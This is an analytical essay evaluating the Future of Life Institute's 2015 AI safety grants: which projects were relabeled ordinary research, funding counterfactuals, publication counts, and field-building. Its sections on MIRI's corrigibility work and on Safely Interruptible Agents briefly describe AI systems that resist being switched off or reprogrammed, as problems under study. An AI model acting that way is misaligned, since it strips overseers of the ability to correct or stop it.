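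Better abstractions let a planner handle larger problems, which is close to what FLI's call described as "the standard goal of making AI more capable". Russell could defend the paper as part of his work on the limits of computation, since a search program has limited time and must select which futures to examine. In his proposal, he promised to study what those limits imply for value alignment. But abstraction is an ordinary topic in planning research, and other planning researchers were studying it for ordinary reasons. If the paper were considered by itself and Russell were less famous, a critic would probably cite it as an example of relabeling. A grant can evidently fund both safety research and ordinary AI research, so a judgement about a grantee may not apply to every paper the grantee writes.

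Safety researchers continued to develop the cooperative game. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve it, which also let them relax the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their larger test problems, the simulated person still chose to teach. Three of the six authors had not worked on the 2016 paper, but Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell had, so this is continued work at Berkeley more than adoption by outsiders. A general survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the game in some detail under the heading of reward learning, along with a later Berkeley method for machines whose designers have stated the reward badly. This is evidence that the idea reached ordinary machine learning researchers, though it doesn't show that they used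 it.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell spent much of the grant's first year explaining why he thought the field needed a new objective. The Future of Life Institute lists 19 of his talks and panels from November 2015 to June 2016. Five were titled "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence", and another was titled "Killer Robots, the End of Humanity, and All That". One of his examples, reported in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, was a machine that cleans a bathroom with a white dress because nobody told it that the dress matters more than the bathroom. In the 2016 paper, he proposed building machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along" instead of giving them fixed purposes.

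In spring 2016 Russell taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" with his Berkeley colleagues Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist. Later that year Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell's leadership. The centre's planned topics included value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning and the effects of human inconsistency, both of which were in his FLI proposal. Dragan, Griffiths and Abbeel joined him, as did Michael Wellman, whose research on trading algorithms FLI had also funded.

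The budget does not support crediting the centre to FLI. Open Philanthropy contributed about sixteen times the amount of FLI's grant. Russell also had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money already had a use, and that Russell would not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding. FLI's grant helped pay for early research in the area the centre took up, and it may have made Russell's plans more convincing, but no source shows that it brought the centre about.

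It is also doubtful that the 2016 paper depended on FLI. Its acknowledgements list FLI and the new centre, but also a DARPA programme, a contract with a defence research office, Berkeley's self-driving research centre and an NSF fellowship for Hadfield-Menell. FLI expected DARPA to turn down most of the work FLI wanted, yet DARPA was helping to pay for one of the clearest pieces of safety research in the round. Open Philanthropy thought Russell was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of, so he would probably have found a way to do the work without FLI, though perhaps with fewer students.

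### Learning from people who give in to temptation

Evans took on the problem that people often act against their own preferences, which the office-supplies game leaves out. His project, *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*, had a recommended grant of $227,212 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). He wanted to learn people's preferences from their choices without assuming that they choose well. He also planned to ask whether a machine could learn all of human values this way.

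*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Earlier methods of inferring preferences allowed for mistakes but treated them as random. The smoker makes the same mistake every day, so such a method would wrongly infer that he wants to smoke, even if it predicted his behaviour very well.

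They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a standard psychological model in which a reward d days away shrinks to 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. If she is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because the two feel like $3.23 and $3.44, but by the thirtieth day she prefers the $100.

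In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, but comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point. Beth, who has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the donuts.

Some invented numbers show what a program can learn from this. Let donuts be worth 10 to Alice, and suppose the shop is four minutes away and the cafe six, with rewards shrinking by the minute. At the start the donuts feel like 10/5 = 2. She heads for the cafe, so the cafe must feel better than that, and its true value V must satisfy

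V/7 > 2, so V > 14

At the shop door, the donuts are worth their full 10 and the cafe is still two minutes away. She gives in, so

V/3 < 10, so V < 30

Alice therefore values the cafe more than the donuts she ate, but at most three times as much. If V is 20 and an eight-minute route avoids the shop, Beth will take it, since 20/9 is more than 2.

The program that Evans and colleagues wrote isn't told how strongly a person discounts future rewards, how erratic she is or what she believes. It calculates the probability of many combinations of these, given the path she took. A longer walk to the cafe might mean that she was avoiding donuts, or that she had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The program assigns some probability to both explanations, whereas a simpler one would infer a single set of preferences.

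Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people. In one experiment, 120 participants rated possible explanations of the two paths, after learning that the walker knew the area and had chosen the cafe before. They rated temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 participants who were not told this wrote their own explanations. For each path, people's three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation for both.

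The third experiment was the hardest test. Fifty people saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once, and 54% of them concluded that the person preferred the cafe. The program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. These percentages measure different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. The participants split 27 to 23, which coin tosses would often produce. The result still counts against the simplest theory, that people assume someone prefers whatever she chooses most often, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

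All three experiments use human judgement as the standard for a correct answer, much as the Duke team did with moral judgements. But people may be good at explaining a stranger's choice of lunch and still be bad at explaining an unusual career or an addiction. Evans and colleagues recognised this problem and made finding a better standard one of their two priorities for further work.

### Did Evans need the grant?

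The paper easily passes the problem-choice test. Evans and colleagues wrote mainly about social networks and recommendations, not dangerous AI, but they designed their method around the difference between what people do and what they would prefer to do. A donut company needs to know only that Alice will buy a donut, but a machine meant to help her needs to know that she would rather not.

However, the research built on earlier work. Evans had co-written a 2009 paper on how people infer one another's social goals, and Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller had already built the programming language they used. Economists and computer scientists also studied preferences for practical purposes. Evans and his colleagues cite work by Ermon, who had modelled how East African herders choose where to migrate. Their paper appeared in December 2015, three months after the grants were due to start, so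 some of the work probably began before the grants.

FLI's grant supported all three authors. Goodman also had money from the US Office of Naval Research, and he and Stuhlmüller had money from DARPA. Judging by the contract numbers, both awards probably predate 2015. Evans lists only FLI as a funder, but he held a research fellowship at Oxford and could probably have written this paper without the grant. The grant may have mattered more for AgentModels.org, an online textbook he produced to explain the approach to safety researchers and other computer scientists, because ordinary research funders seldom pay for online textbooks.

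Later researchers took up the same problem. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people must choose between two options without knowing all the facts, harder decisions reveal more about their preferences. For example, a doctor's decisions in borderline cases show how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment, which her decisions in obvious cases do not. The method can recover preferences even from people who decide imperfectly. The paper makes progress on the question Evans asked, but that does not show that it depended on his answer.

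### MIRI and the price of a theorem

MIRI had the longest history with the subject. According to Open Philanthropy, it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001. It spent its first years mostly publicising the problem and turned to technical research in 2013.

Benja Fallenstein's grant funded more of that research. The proposal compared MIRI's position to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the equation for rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could build a spacecraft. MIRI would study very simple models of powerful AI in the same spirit. It hoped, for example, to improve its models of "corrigible" agents, which do not resist when their programmers try to correct them. Most goals give a machine a reason to resist, because it will not achieve its present goal if people switch it off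 or reprogram it.

MIRI's best-known result on FLI's list is about mathematical uncertainty. Standard probability theory treats a reasoner as if it already knew every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine does, and one that has to predict what its own program will do cannot always run the program first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test for whether a reasoner has reasonable beliefs about logical consequences it has not yet worked out.

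"Logical Induction" describes a stock market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's beliefs are the prices. If it thinks a statement is 50% likely, it will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner passes the paper's test, roughly, if no trader who calculates reasonably fast and limits possible losses can make unlimited profits from its prices.

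Suppose the reasoner prices "this number is prime" at 40 cents and "this number is not prime" at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them will be worth a dollar. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new numbers, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a reasoner that passes the test must eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that meeting this single requirement also gives the reasoner other good habits, such as learning patterns in mathematics before proofs are available and trusting its own future reasoning.

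This is far from a usable program. *Logical Induction* (2016), which gives the full account, compares the method to an ideal theory of prediction that no computer can carry out, rather than to practical algorithms. It calls the method a first step towards understanding machines that reason about themselves.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five pieces of MIRI's recent research, using its own advisers and eight outside academics. It judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also tentatively concluded that the research was less likely to reduce the danger than other work it might fund, especially if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. No outside academic reviewed the stock market result, because it was not yet written up. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little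 time would not be impressed.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a researcher at Cambridge, did impress their reviewer with a paper on programs that reason about themselves. They presented it in August 2015, a month before FLI's grants were due to begin, so Fallenstein was already doing the kind of work that FLI later funded.

Open Philanthropy's review distinguishes whether research is about safety from whether it is useful, two questions that critics of the round sometimes confuse. MIRI's research was about safety in every sense, but experts disagreed about whether it was useful, so a funder could avoid relabeling completely and still spend its money badly.

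### Christiano's absent supervisor

Paul Christiano proposed to study a compromise between human control and machine independence. Requiring a person to approve every decision makes a system slow and expensive, but without that approval it may pursue a mistaken goal. In his approach, the system does what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved.

A shopping assistant working this way might pass one purchase in a hundred to its owner, learn from her decisions and predict her answers for the other 99. Christiano named two problems with this scheme. The assistant may predict wrongly, and a disastrous purchase would have a 99% chance of being one the owner never sees. A decision may also be too complicated for the owner to judge, in which case a perfect prediction of her answer would not help.

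Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than any of Open Philanthropy's other technical advisers. FLI's list of publications from the first year does not name him as an author. He was the first author of a 2017 paper on a related idea, in which people compare pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and the machine learns from these comparisons what reward to pursue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this method alongside Russell's game. The paper has similar aims to the FLI grant, but there is no sign that FLI paid for it.

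Money does not seem to have been Christiano's main constraint for long. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), he offered about $120,000 to other independent researchers, at $10,000 a month for full-time work. He was employed as a researcher by then, so the offer is weak evidence of what he could afford in 2015. But it shows how quickly someone in his position could go from receiving grants to giving them.

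### AI Impacts and a part-time researcher

AI Impacts tries to work out when machines might match human abilities and what would happen then. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FLI gave it $49,310 and FHI gave it $8,700. The two grants together would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

AI Impacts had already made a first estimate of the brain's computing power and begun collecting examples of sudden technological progress, and in its proposal it promised to continue both. The estimate was based on how many connections in a network a computer can follow in a second, whereas most comparisons count arithmetic operations. Because a brain spends much of its effort passing signals between cells, a measure of communication may give a fairer idea of when computers will have enough hardware to do what a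 brain does.

This project would do worse than Ziebart's if judged by the continuity test alone, but it was not relabeling, because its research had been about advanced AI from the start.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Open Philanthropy thought the recipients of eight of the grants were somewhat likely to do similar work without them. Fallenstein was presumably one of the eight, because Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community. AI Impacts, Christiano and Evans may have been others.

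For MIRI, the judgement looks right. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and covered nearly all of that with the year's income. Even a grant at the top of FLI's range for projects, $500,000 over three years, would have covered only about a tenth of its yearly costs. AI Impacts needed the money much more. Grace wrote that the two grants meant it was "no longer in urgent need of support", which implies that it had been. She might have found another donor or worked unpaid for a time, but the small FLI grant is more likely to have kept research going than Russell's much larger one.

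FLI's call did little to screen for this problem. FLI wanted projects that were unlikely to get money from the NSF, DARPA or a company, and MIRI and AI Impacts fit that description. But both had support from private donors who cared about AI risk, and the call did not mention such donors. A project could therefore meet FLI's criteria and still have money available elsewhere.

This doubt applies less to MIRI than to most of the machine learning grantees, because MIRI does only safety research and any money the grant freed there would stay in that field. MIRI's executive director told Open Philanthropy that he could use a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, about twice what MIRI had, mostly for more researchers. FLI's grant may not have caused the results that FLI lists, but it probably paid for more research of the same kind. The value of that research depends on whether MIRI's critics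 or its defenders were right about it.

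## What the projects have in common and where they differ

MIRI's project and Ermon's both continued existing research, and both would probably have gone ahead without FLI. Only Ermon's looks like relabeling, because MIRI's research had been about dangerous AI from the start. Because a single test can mislead, the table below applies all four to fourteen of the 32 project grants.

A pass in any column counts in the project's favour. "Mixed" means some of the work passes and some fails. The words in brackets show how firm each verdict is.

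| Grantee | Continuity | Funding | Problem choice | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ermon | Fails (sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Fails (sure) | Unresolved |
| Platzer | Mixed (fairly sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Mixed (fairly sure) | Unresolved |
| Aiken | Passes (unsure) | Passes (unsure) | Passes (unsure) | Unresolved |
| Ziebart | Fails (sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Unresolved |
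| Liang | Mixed (fairly sure) | Unresolved | Passes (fairly sure) | Unresolved |
| Dietterich | Mixed (fairly sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Mixed (fairly sure) | Passes (unsure) |
| Conitzer | Passes (fairly sure) | Fails (unsure) | Passes (fairly sure) | Unresolved |
| Weld | Mixed (unsure) | Unresolved | Passes (fairly sure) | Unresolved |
| Wooldridge | Passes (unsure) | Passes (unsure) | Mixed (unsure) | Unresolved |
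| Russell | Mixed (fairly sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Passes, except for one planning paper (sure) | Passes (unsure) |
| Evans | Mixed (fairly sure) | Fails (unsure) | Passes (sure) | Unresolved |
| Fallenstein (MIRI) | Fails (sure) | Fails (fairly sure) | Passes (sure) | Unresolved |
| Christiano | Fails (fairly sure) | Fails (unsure) | Passes (sure) | Unresolved |
| Grace (AI Impacts) | Fails (sure) | Passes (fairly sure) | Passes (sure) | Unresolved |

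Nine of the fourteen projects fail the funding test and nine pass the problem-choice test. Five projects, those of Conitzer, Russell, Evans, Fallenstein and Christiano, fail the first and pass the second. Safety or ethics determined what these five researchers studied, but they would probably have studied it without the grants. Among the fourteen projects, grants that changed little were more common than false descriptions.

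Ermon's and Ziebart's projects fail all three tests that bear on relabeling, and so does some of Platzer's and Dietterich's early work. This proportion, four grants in fourteen, can't be extended to the whole round because the table is far from a random sample. It includes both the grants most likely to have been relabeled and those of the best-known safety researchers.

### Why some projects changed direction

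The four groups whose work looks at least partly relabeled each had a mathematical method that was older than the grant, and each had received money from the NSF or DARPA. The obvious next question for such a group is the one its last paper left open, and Ermon's and Ziebart's groups didn't need an opinion about AI safety to find theirs. Ermon's group had shown that parity constraints could be shorter, and then asked how much shorter. Ziebart's group had made cautious predictions of labels, and went on to make cautious predictions of numbers.

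Evans and the Duke team started with a question and looked for tools they might use to answer it. Evans took a model of temptation from psychology, and the Duke team ranked patients with a model also used to rank competitors in matches.

Technical groups could change direction too. Liang's group started with as much existing mathematics as Ziebart's, but it changed its goal from answering as many questions as possible to never answering wrongly. Certigrad, if it came from Aiken's grant, made a similar change by replacing good test results with a complete proof.

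Platzer's and Dietterich's groups did their most conventional research in the first year and moved closer to safety problems later. Papers that appear within months of an award usually come from research that began before it. An assessment that covers work only through 2016 will therefore tend to find more relabeling than one that continues to 2018.

### When the tests disagree

Russell's cooperative game is the best example of work that looked new but would probably have happened without FLI's grant. Russell was already committed to the subject and DARPA helped pay for the paper, so comparing only the publications could give FLI too much credit for the change. The kidney study, which also had several other funders, is a weaker example. AI Impacts is the opposite case. It continued two pieces of work it had already begun, but it had been short of money, so the grant may have made more difference.

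Old methods can also become useful to safety researchers. Berkeley's safety researchers tested the cooperative game with Ziebart's 2008 algorithm, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone outside his group used the work he produced with the grant. FLI deserves no credit for the algorithm, which predates the grant, and the algorithm's usefulness does not make his later papers safety research.

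Dietterich's project is closer to what defenders of the round have in mind, because one of its co-authors, Hendrycks, later became a prominent author on safety. But Dietterich's group may have learned as much from Hendrycks as he did from them.

### How many of the 43 publications had peer review?

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* counts "43 Published, peer-reviewed papers" among the grantees' achievements. In 2017 Open Philanthropy repeated the figure as a rough measure of how far the round had exposed researchers to ideas about AI safety. The description is too generous. The publication details that the Future of Life Institute gives on its website divide the 43 items as follows:

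- 27 appeared in a journal or the main proceedings of a conference, or were about to;
- 8 came from workshops or a symposium, where review is often lighter;
- 8 show no sign of peer review. They are two technical reports, a working paper, three preprints and two papers for which FLI names no journal or conference.

Some of the last eight may have passed peer review elsewhere or later, so the number of peer-reviewed papers could be higher than 35. It cannot be 43 if only results of the grants count, because one of the technical reports, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* by Nivel and colleagues, dates from 2013, two years before FLI awarded any money. Nivel later co-wrote a paper with Bas Steunebrink, a grantee at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, so the report was probably background to Steunebrink's project that somebody added by mistake. FLI's annual report leaves it out and lists 42 entries,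 but still gives the total as 43.

The list is also concentrated in a few projects. According to the Future of Life Institute, the papers came from 18 of the 37 grantees. Fallenstein's grant produced six, and the grants to Ermon and to Francesca Rossi, who studied ethical constraints on group decisions, produced four each. Together, they produced a third of the 42 papers in the annual report. Counting papers favours fields that publish short conference papers, and would treat Boddington's book as a single item.

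### What the publications are about

The counts here are new, because FLI did not sort the publications by subject. A paper counts as safety if it deals with a harm that AI might do, or with making AI follow people's wishes or moral rules. It counts as reliability if it deals only with a property that makes a system more dependable, such as proven accuracy, well-calibrated uncertainty, explanation, robustness or privacy. Other papers count as neither.

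For most of the 43 papers, the counts are based on the title and FLI's summary, which is usually a sentence or two, although the full text would be ideal. Where the title and summary suggest different classifications, the counts follow the title, because FLI had a reason to emphasise safety.

| Group | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety problem | 19 | 44% |
| Reliability property only | 17 | 40% |
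| Neither | 7 | 16% |

Ten of the 19 safety papers concern ethics or law, including one by the grantee Peter Asaro on liability when an autonomous system does harm. The nine safety papers on other subjects concern AI that is dangerous or hard to control, or learning what people want. A critic who thinks Musk's money should have gone only to those problems would count nine relevant papers, or about one in five.

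*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, is one of those nine, and its whole subject is a safety problem. It came from Bostrom's centre and had a co-author at Google DeepMind. Suppose a warehouse robot learns from rewards, and someone switches it off whenever it gets too close to a staircase. The robot may treat each interruption as a loss and learn to avoid the person with the switch. Armstrong and Orseau looked for ways to make such a learner ignore interruptions in its training data, so that it has no reason to prevent them.

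The reliability group includes all four papers from Ermon's group and both from Ziebart's. It also includes two papers on differential privacy from the grant of David Parkes, an economist and computer scientist at Harvard. A calculation is differentially private if its results hardly depend on any one person's data. For two databases D and D′ that differ in a single person's record, and any set of results S, it must satisfy

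P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

One paper, by Tossou and Dimitrakakis, applies this idea to multi-armed bandits, problems in which a program must learn which option is best while choosing among them. A clinic faces such a problem when it compares two treatments on successive patients. Its choice for the next patient depends on how earlier patients fared, so an outsider who sees the choices might work out a patient's result, and privacy protection limits how much the outsider can learn.

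Parkes had promised this research. He proposed to study how to design rules for large numbers of AI systems with different owners, and his abstract mentioned private versions of the bandit problem. FLI had also asked in its call for proposals how far people could protect their privacy as AI improved. But a hospital or an online shop would want the same privacy guarantee for ordinary reasons. FLI says the two papers help with security and with cooperation among more kinds of agents, which is a rather indirect link to the dangers of advanced AI.

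The seven papers in neither group include Bai and Russell's work on planning. FLI's summary gives no safety reason for it and mentions only the "further foresight" that the method gives artificial agents. Another, also from Russell's grant, is a study of robots that infer a human partner's goal. FLI connects it with learning what people want, but the benefit named in its title is better performance. Another reader could reasonably put this study in the safety group, and could move three or four other papers as well.

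The sorting rule works worst for MIRI. Of the six papers from Fallenstein's grant, only Jessica Taylor's proposal for machines that pursue a goal moderately instead of pushing it to extremes falls in the safety group. Three others concern reliability, and the remaining two concern neither safety nor reliability but abstract questions about logic and games. Yet MIRI did this research for the sake of safety. A paper's subject is therefore a poor guide to its author's motive, so the 24 papers outside the safety group should not all be counted as relabeling.

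The list also stops too early to represent the whole round. FLI spent $2.6 million in 2016, about $2.2 million (84%) of it on research projects, but most of those payments were first instalments on grants that continued until 2018. Certigrad, the kidney study and the guarantee for unfamiliar categories all credit FLI and came out after the list ended. By the same rule, the kidney study would count as a safety paper and the other two as reliability papers. A count for the whole round would have to include the publications in the grantees' final reports.

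### How grantees described their aims over time

Every applicant had to explain to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) how the research would make AI more robust or beneficial, so grantees' statements to other audiences are more revealing. FLI quoted three prominent winners when it announced the grants, and each emphasised something different.

Dietterich said that his grant would "launch work" on unknown unknowns, and FLI presented the project as a break with traditional research. His group was already comparing anomaly detectors by 2013, so "launch" describes the project's later work better than its first year. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who planned to make robots explain their decisions, described her aim as transparency. Rossi welcomed the programme's "emphasis on safe AI and multidisciplinarity" and said that it filled a gap in international funding. Her remark supports FLI's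 case on the funding test, although new grantees have good reason to speak well of their funder.

In September 2015 Rossi gave a talk called "Safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decision making systems". The titles of her 2016 papers and talks refer to ethics and morality but not to safety. She may simply have taken up the ethical half of her project first.

Russell, Christiano and MIRI's researchers described their work as safety research throughout, as expected, since they had done so before the grants. Dietterich also did so from 2015 to at least 2024, though he was thinking more of accidents and misuse than of superintelligence.

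Platzer kept the description in the narrower sense of vehicles that do not crash. His project list still includes the FLI grant, and the entry opens with the same words as the proposal summary Kumar published in 2016. This is weak evidence of his present aims, since leaving an old summary on a website takes no effort.

Ermon comes closest to having stopped describing his work as safety research. In the article about his project, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes his hope that better computers, algorithms and models will eventually "prevent all accidents". But two of his group's first papers from the grant do not mention safety, and later profiles give a different motive for the research. He seems to have presented it as safety work mainly to FLI.

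Conitzer described his subject as ethics, from his proposal to his later essay on automated moral decisions, and never claimed to be preventing an AI catastrophe.

Grantees' statements about safety don't reliably show what they studied. Ermon and Platzer both spent the first year of the grant extending methods they already had, though only Platzer kept describing his work as safety research. Conitzer dismissed the danger that worried Musk, but his team still designed a study around people's values.

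### Could grants this small redirect a laboratory?

The grants were less secure than their three-year budgets suggest. Open Philanthropy reported that FLI had to issue most of them as a series of one-year grants because of how FLI itself was funded. Based on comments from grantees and on Dewey's experience, Open Philanthropy thought true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan research, hire people and get university approval. It considered this a minor lesson that hardly affected its view of the round.

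Grant size matters to the question of relabeling because a professor who wants a student to write a doctoral thesis on an unfamiliar subject has to be confident of paying that student for several years. If a doctorate takes five years and a student costs at least $60,000 a year, the total is at least $300,000. Russell's grant was the only one in the table that large.

FLI's rules also let grantees spend the money on summer salaries, release from teaching, sabbatical projects, or help with writing a book, all of which suited individuals better than laboratories. Boddington's book on codes of ethics is a good example of what a modest grant could achieve this way. But a laboratory with several other funders, such as Platzer's, had little reason to reorganise itself for FLI.

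Grant size does not explain which projects changed direction. Ermon's $250,000 grant was about two and a half times the size of Aiken's, yet Aiken's plan departed further from existing research. Much seems to have depended on individual researchers. The Future of Life Institute's list of workshops funded by its grants includes the MIRI workshop that Selsam attended before he published Certigrad and Steinhardt's workshop on reliable machine learning. The institute's money may therefore have influenced Selsam and Steinhardt through the people they met as well as by funding their projects.

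## Whether the grants made AI safety respectable in academia

Defenders of the 2015 grants can accept that some projects were relabeled and still think the grants worked. They argue that before 2015 a computer scientist who raised the dangers of advanced AI risked looking foolish, which kept able people away. A peer-reviewed competition let well-known professors attach their names to the subject and paid for students and workshops. On this view, Ermon's grant could be worthwhile even if he would have written the same papers without it, because a student elsewhere could point to Stanford's involvement when proposing a less conventional project.

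In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy listed "increasing the perceived legitimacy and necessity of AI safety research" among the grant round's benefits, but was uncertain how large the benefits were. Defending the grants on this basis requires separate evidence for three claims: that more academics took part in AI safety research, that government funders followed FLI's lead, and that AI researchers in general came to value the subject more.

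### Eighty-seven workshops and one in New York

By FLI's count, grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops by early 2017, a little over two per grant in a year and a half. Many professors go to that many anyway, so the total doesn't show that anyone new had joined the field.

A single workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, is better evidence. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a one-day meeting in New York on 23 June. He organised it with Liang, Dietterich, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. They asked for papers on three subjects:

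- robustness, such as how a system can identify bad inputs and act conservatively when failure is costly;
- adaptation, such as what a system should do if its new data have nothing in common with its training data;
- monitoring, or how people can judge whether a large system still works well, and intervene if it doesn't.

Most of this was close to what Liang and Dietterich had proposed to FLI, but one question went further: how should a machine act in a radically new situation when it is unsure what its goal is? That question is part of value alignment, and it appeared in an ordinary call for papers at a mainstream conference.

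Open Philanthropy reported that the FLI grant supported the workshop and thought it had helped to build the field, though Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Steinhardt, Liang and Dietterich all worked on FLI-funded projects, and MIRI also had a grant, so most of the organisers already had ties to FLI's funding. But the workshop continued, with a second that December at NIPS, another leading conference, and a third at ICML in 2017. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, co-sponsored the second workshop, which had 29 papers. David Duvenaud of Toronto and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, from Russell's group, had joined its organisers.

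A recurring workshop gives students somewhere to publish work that reviewers elsewhere might find odd. The workshop is the strongest evidence that the grants brought academics together around safety, although nobody seems to have counted how many contributors were new to the subject.

### The NSF's letter

On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced the awards, the National Science Foundation invited proposals on intelligent systems that monitor themselves. Its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) said that a robust system must recognise its own limits, predict its own breakdown and act appropriately. It also said that the usual measures, such as the share of words a speech program gets wrong, gave a very incomplete picture of how useful a system would be in the real world. Its suggested topics included measures of uncertainty, self-diagnosis, self-repair, and how to ensure that a system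 behaves properly after its release.

Russell influenced the wording of the NSF letter. According to Open Philanthropy, he argued for language similar to that of FLI's call. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director and one of the NSF letter's two contacts, had approached him partly because of FLI's open letter. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition also played a part. Research funded by the grants could not have played a part, because no grant could start before 1 September. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over NSF and DARPA calls than it had expected.

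The NSF also promised less in the letter than its title might suggest. It stated that this was "neither a special competition nor a new program", and that any awards would come from an existing budget. Self-monitoring proposals would compete with everything else the programme received. The letter does not mention safety, and the NSF attributed the interest in these topics to researchers the programme already served.

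The letter also raises a problem for FLI, which had wanted to fund research that would generally be a poor candidate for NSF money. Before FLI's grants began, the NSF was inviting proposals on subjects much like Dietterich's. If FLI helped bring that about, it also weakened the case that its own grantees could not get funding elsewhere.

Later NSF calls went further. In one for "Smart and Autonomous Systems", probably from 2016 judging by its number, the agency asked for machines that could detect their own limitations and account for ethical norms. NSF officials gave the example of a vehicle that detects when conditions are unsuitable for self-driving. In 2023, through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the NSF invited research on systems that withstand extreme events and on monitoring for unsafe behaviour, both of which had featured in FLI proposals in 2015. By then a government agency was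 openly funding AI safety. But it ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Open Philanthropy, so one of the private funders of the 2015 round was again involved.

### DARPA and explainable AI

Open Philanthropy also suggested that a DARPA programme on explainable AI "may be related" to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection.

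In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give military reasons for the programme, which DARPA launched in May 2017. An intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from software that often raises false alarms needs to know what the recommendation is based on. Someone directing a self-driving vehicle needs to know when it is likely to fail. The most accurate methods, especially deep learning, tend to be the hardest to explain. DARPA therefore paid eleven teams to develop more explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Among other tests, it planned to compare people who used a system with explanations to people who used it without them.

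FLI had funded similar research, Veloso's project on robots that explain their decisions. DARPA began planning its programme in 2015, so FLI could have had some influence on it. But the spread of deep learning through military and civilian software is enough to explain DARPA's interest, and without evidence of a link, the programme should not count in the grants' favour.

### What AI researchers told the surveys

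Finding out whether the grants changed opinion would require asking AI researchers the same question before and after 2015. No comparable survey from before the round seems to exist. The earliest useful one dates from 2016, some months after the grants began. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports its results, and the first author, Katja Grace, ran AI Impacts, which was itself a grantee.

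According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 48% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on minimising the potential risks of AI, and 12% thought it should give less. This support was substantial given that respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, at 5%.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of AI researchers in a later survey wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016 (first published as 48%). Some of the increase may come from how the surveys described AI safety. The 2016 survey described it as research on minimising AI's risks. The later survey described it as research on making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would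 object to.

Both surveys also asked what priority safety research should have relative to its current level. If safety research grew between the surveys, a respondent who wanted still more in 2019 was asking for a higher level than one who gave the same answer in 2016, and the figures would understate the change in opinion. It is impossible to say which effect was larger.

The increase in support for AI safety probably did not come from researchers expecting human-level machines much sooner. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which draws on the same later survey, researchers who took part for the first time in late 2019 had similar expectations to those surveyed in 2016. Among people who answered both surveys, the date by which they gave such machines a 50% chance moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Support may have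 grown because safety research became more respectable, or because machine learning was increasingly used in products that people needed to rely on.

### What else happened between 2014 and 2016

Several other events could have made safety more respectable, and most of them came close together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people |
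| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's donation and FLI's call |
| July 2015 | FLI announces the awards |
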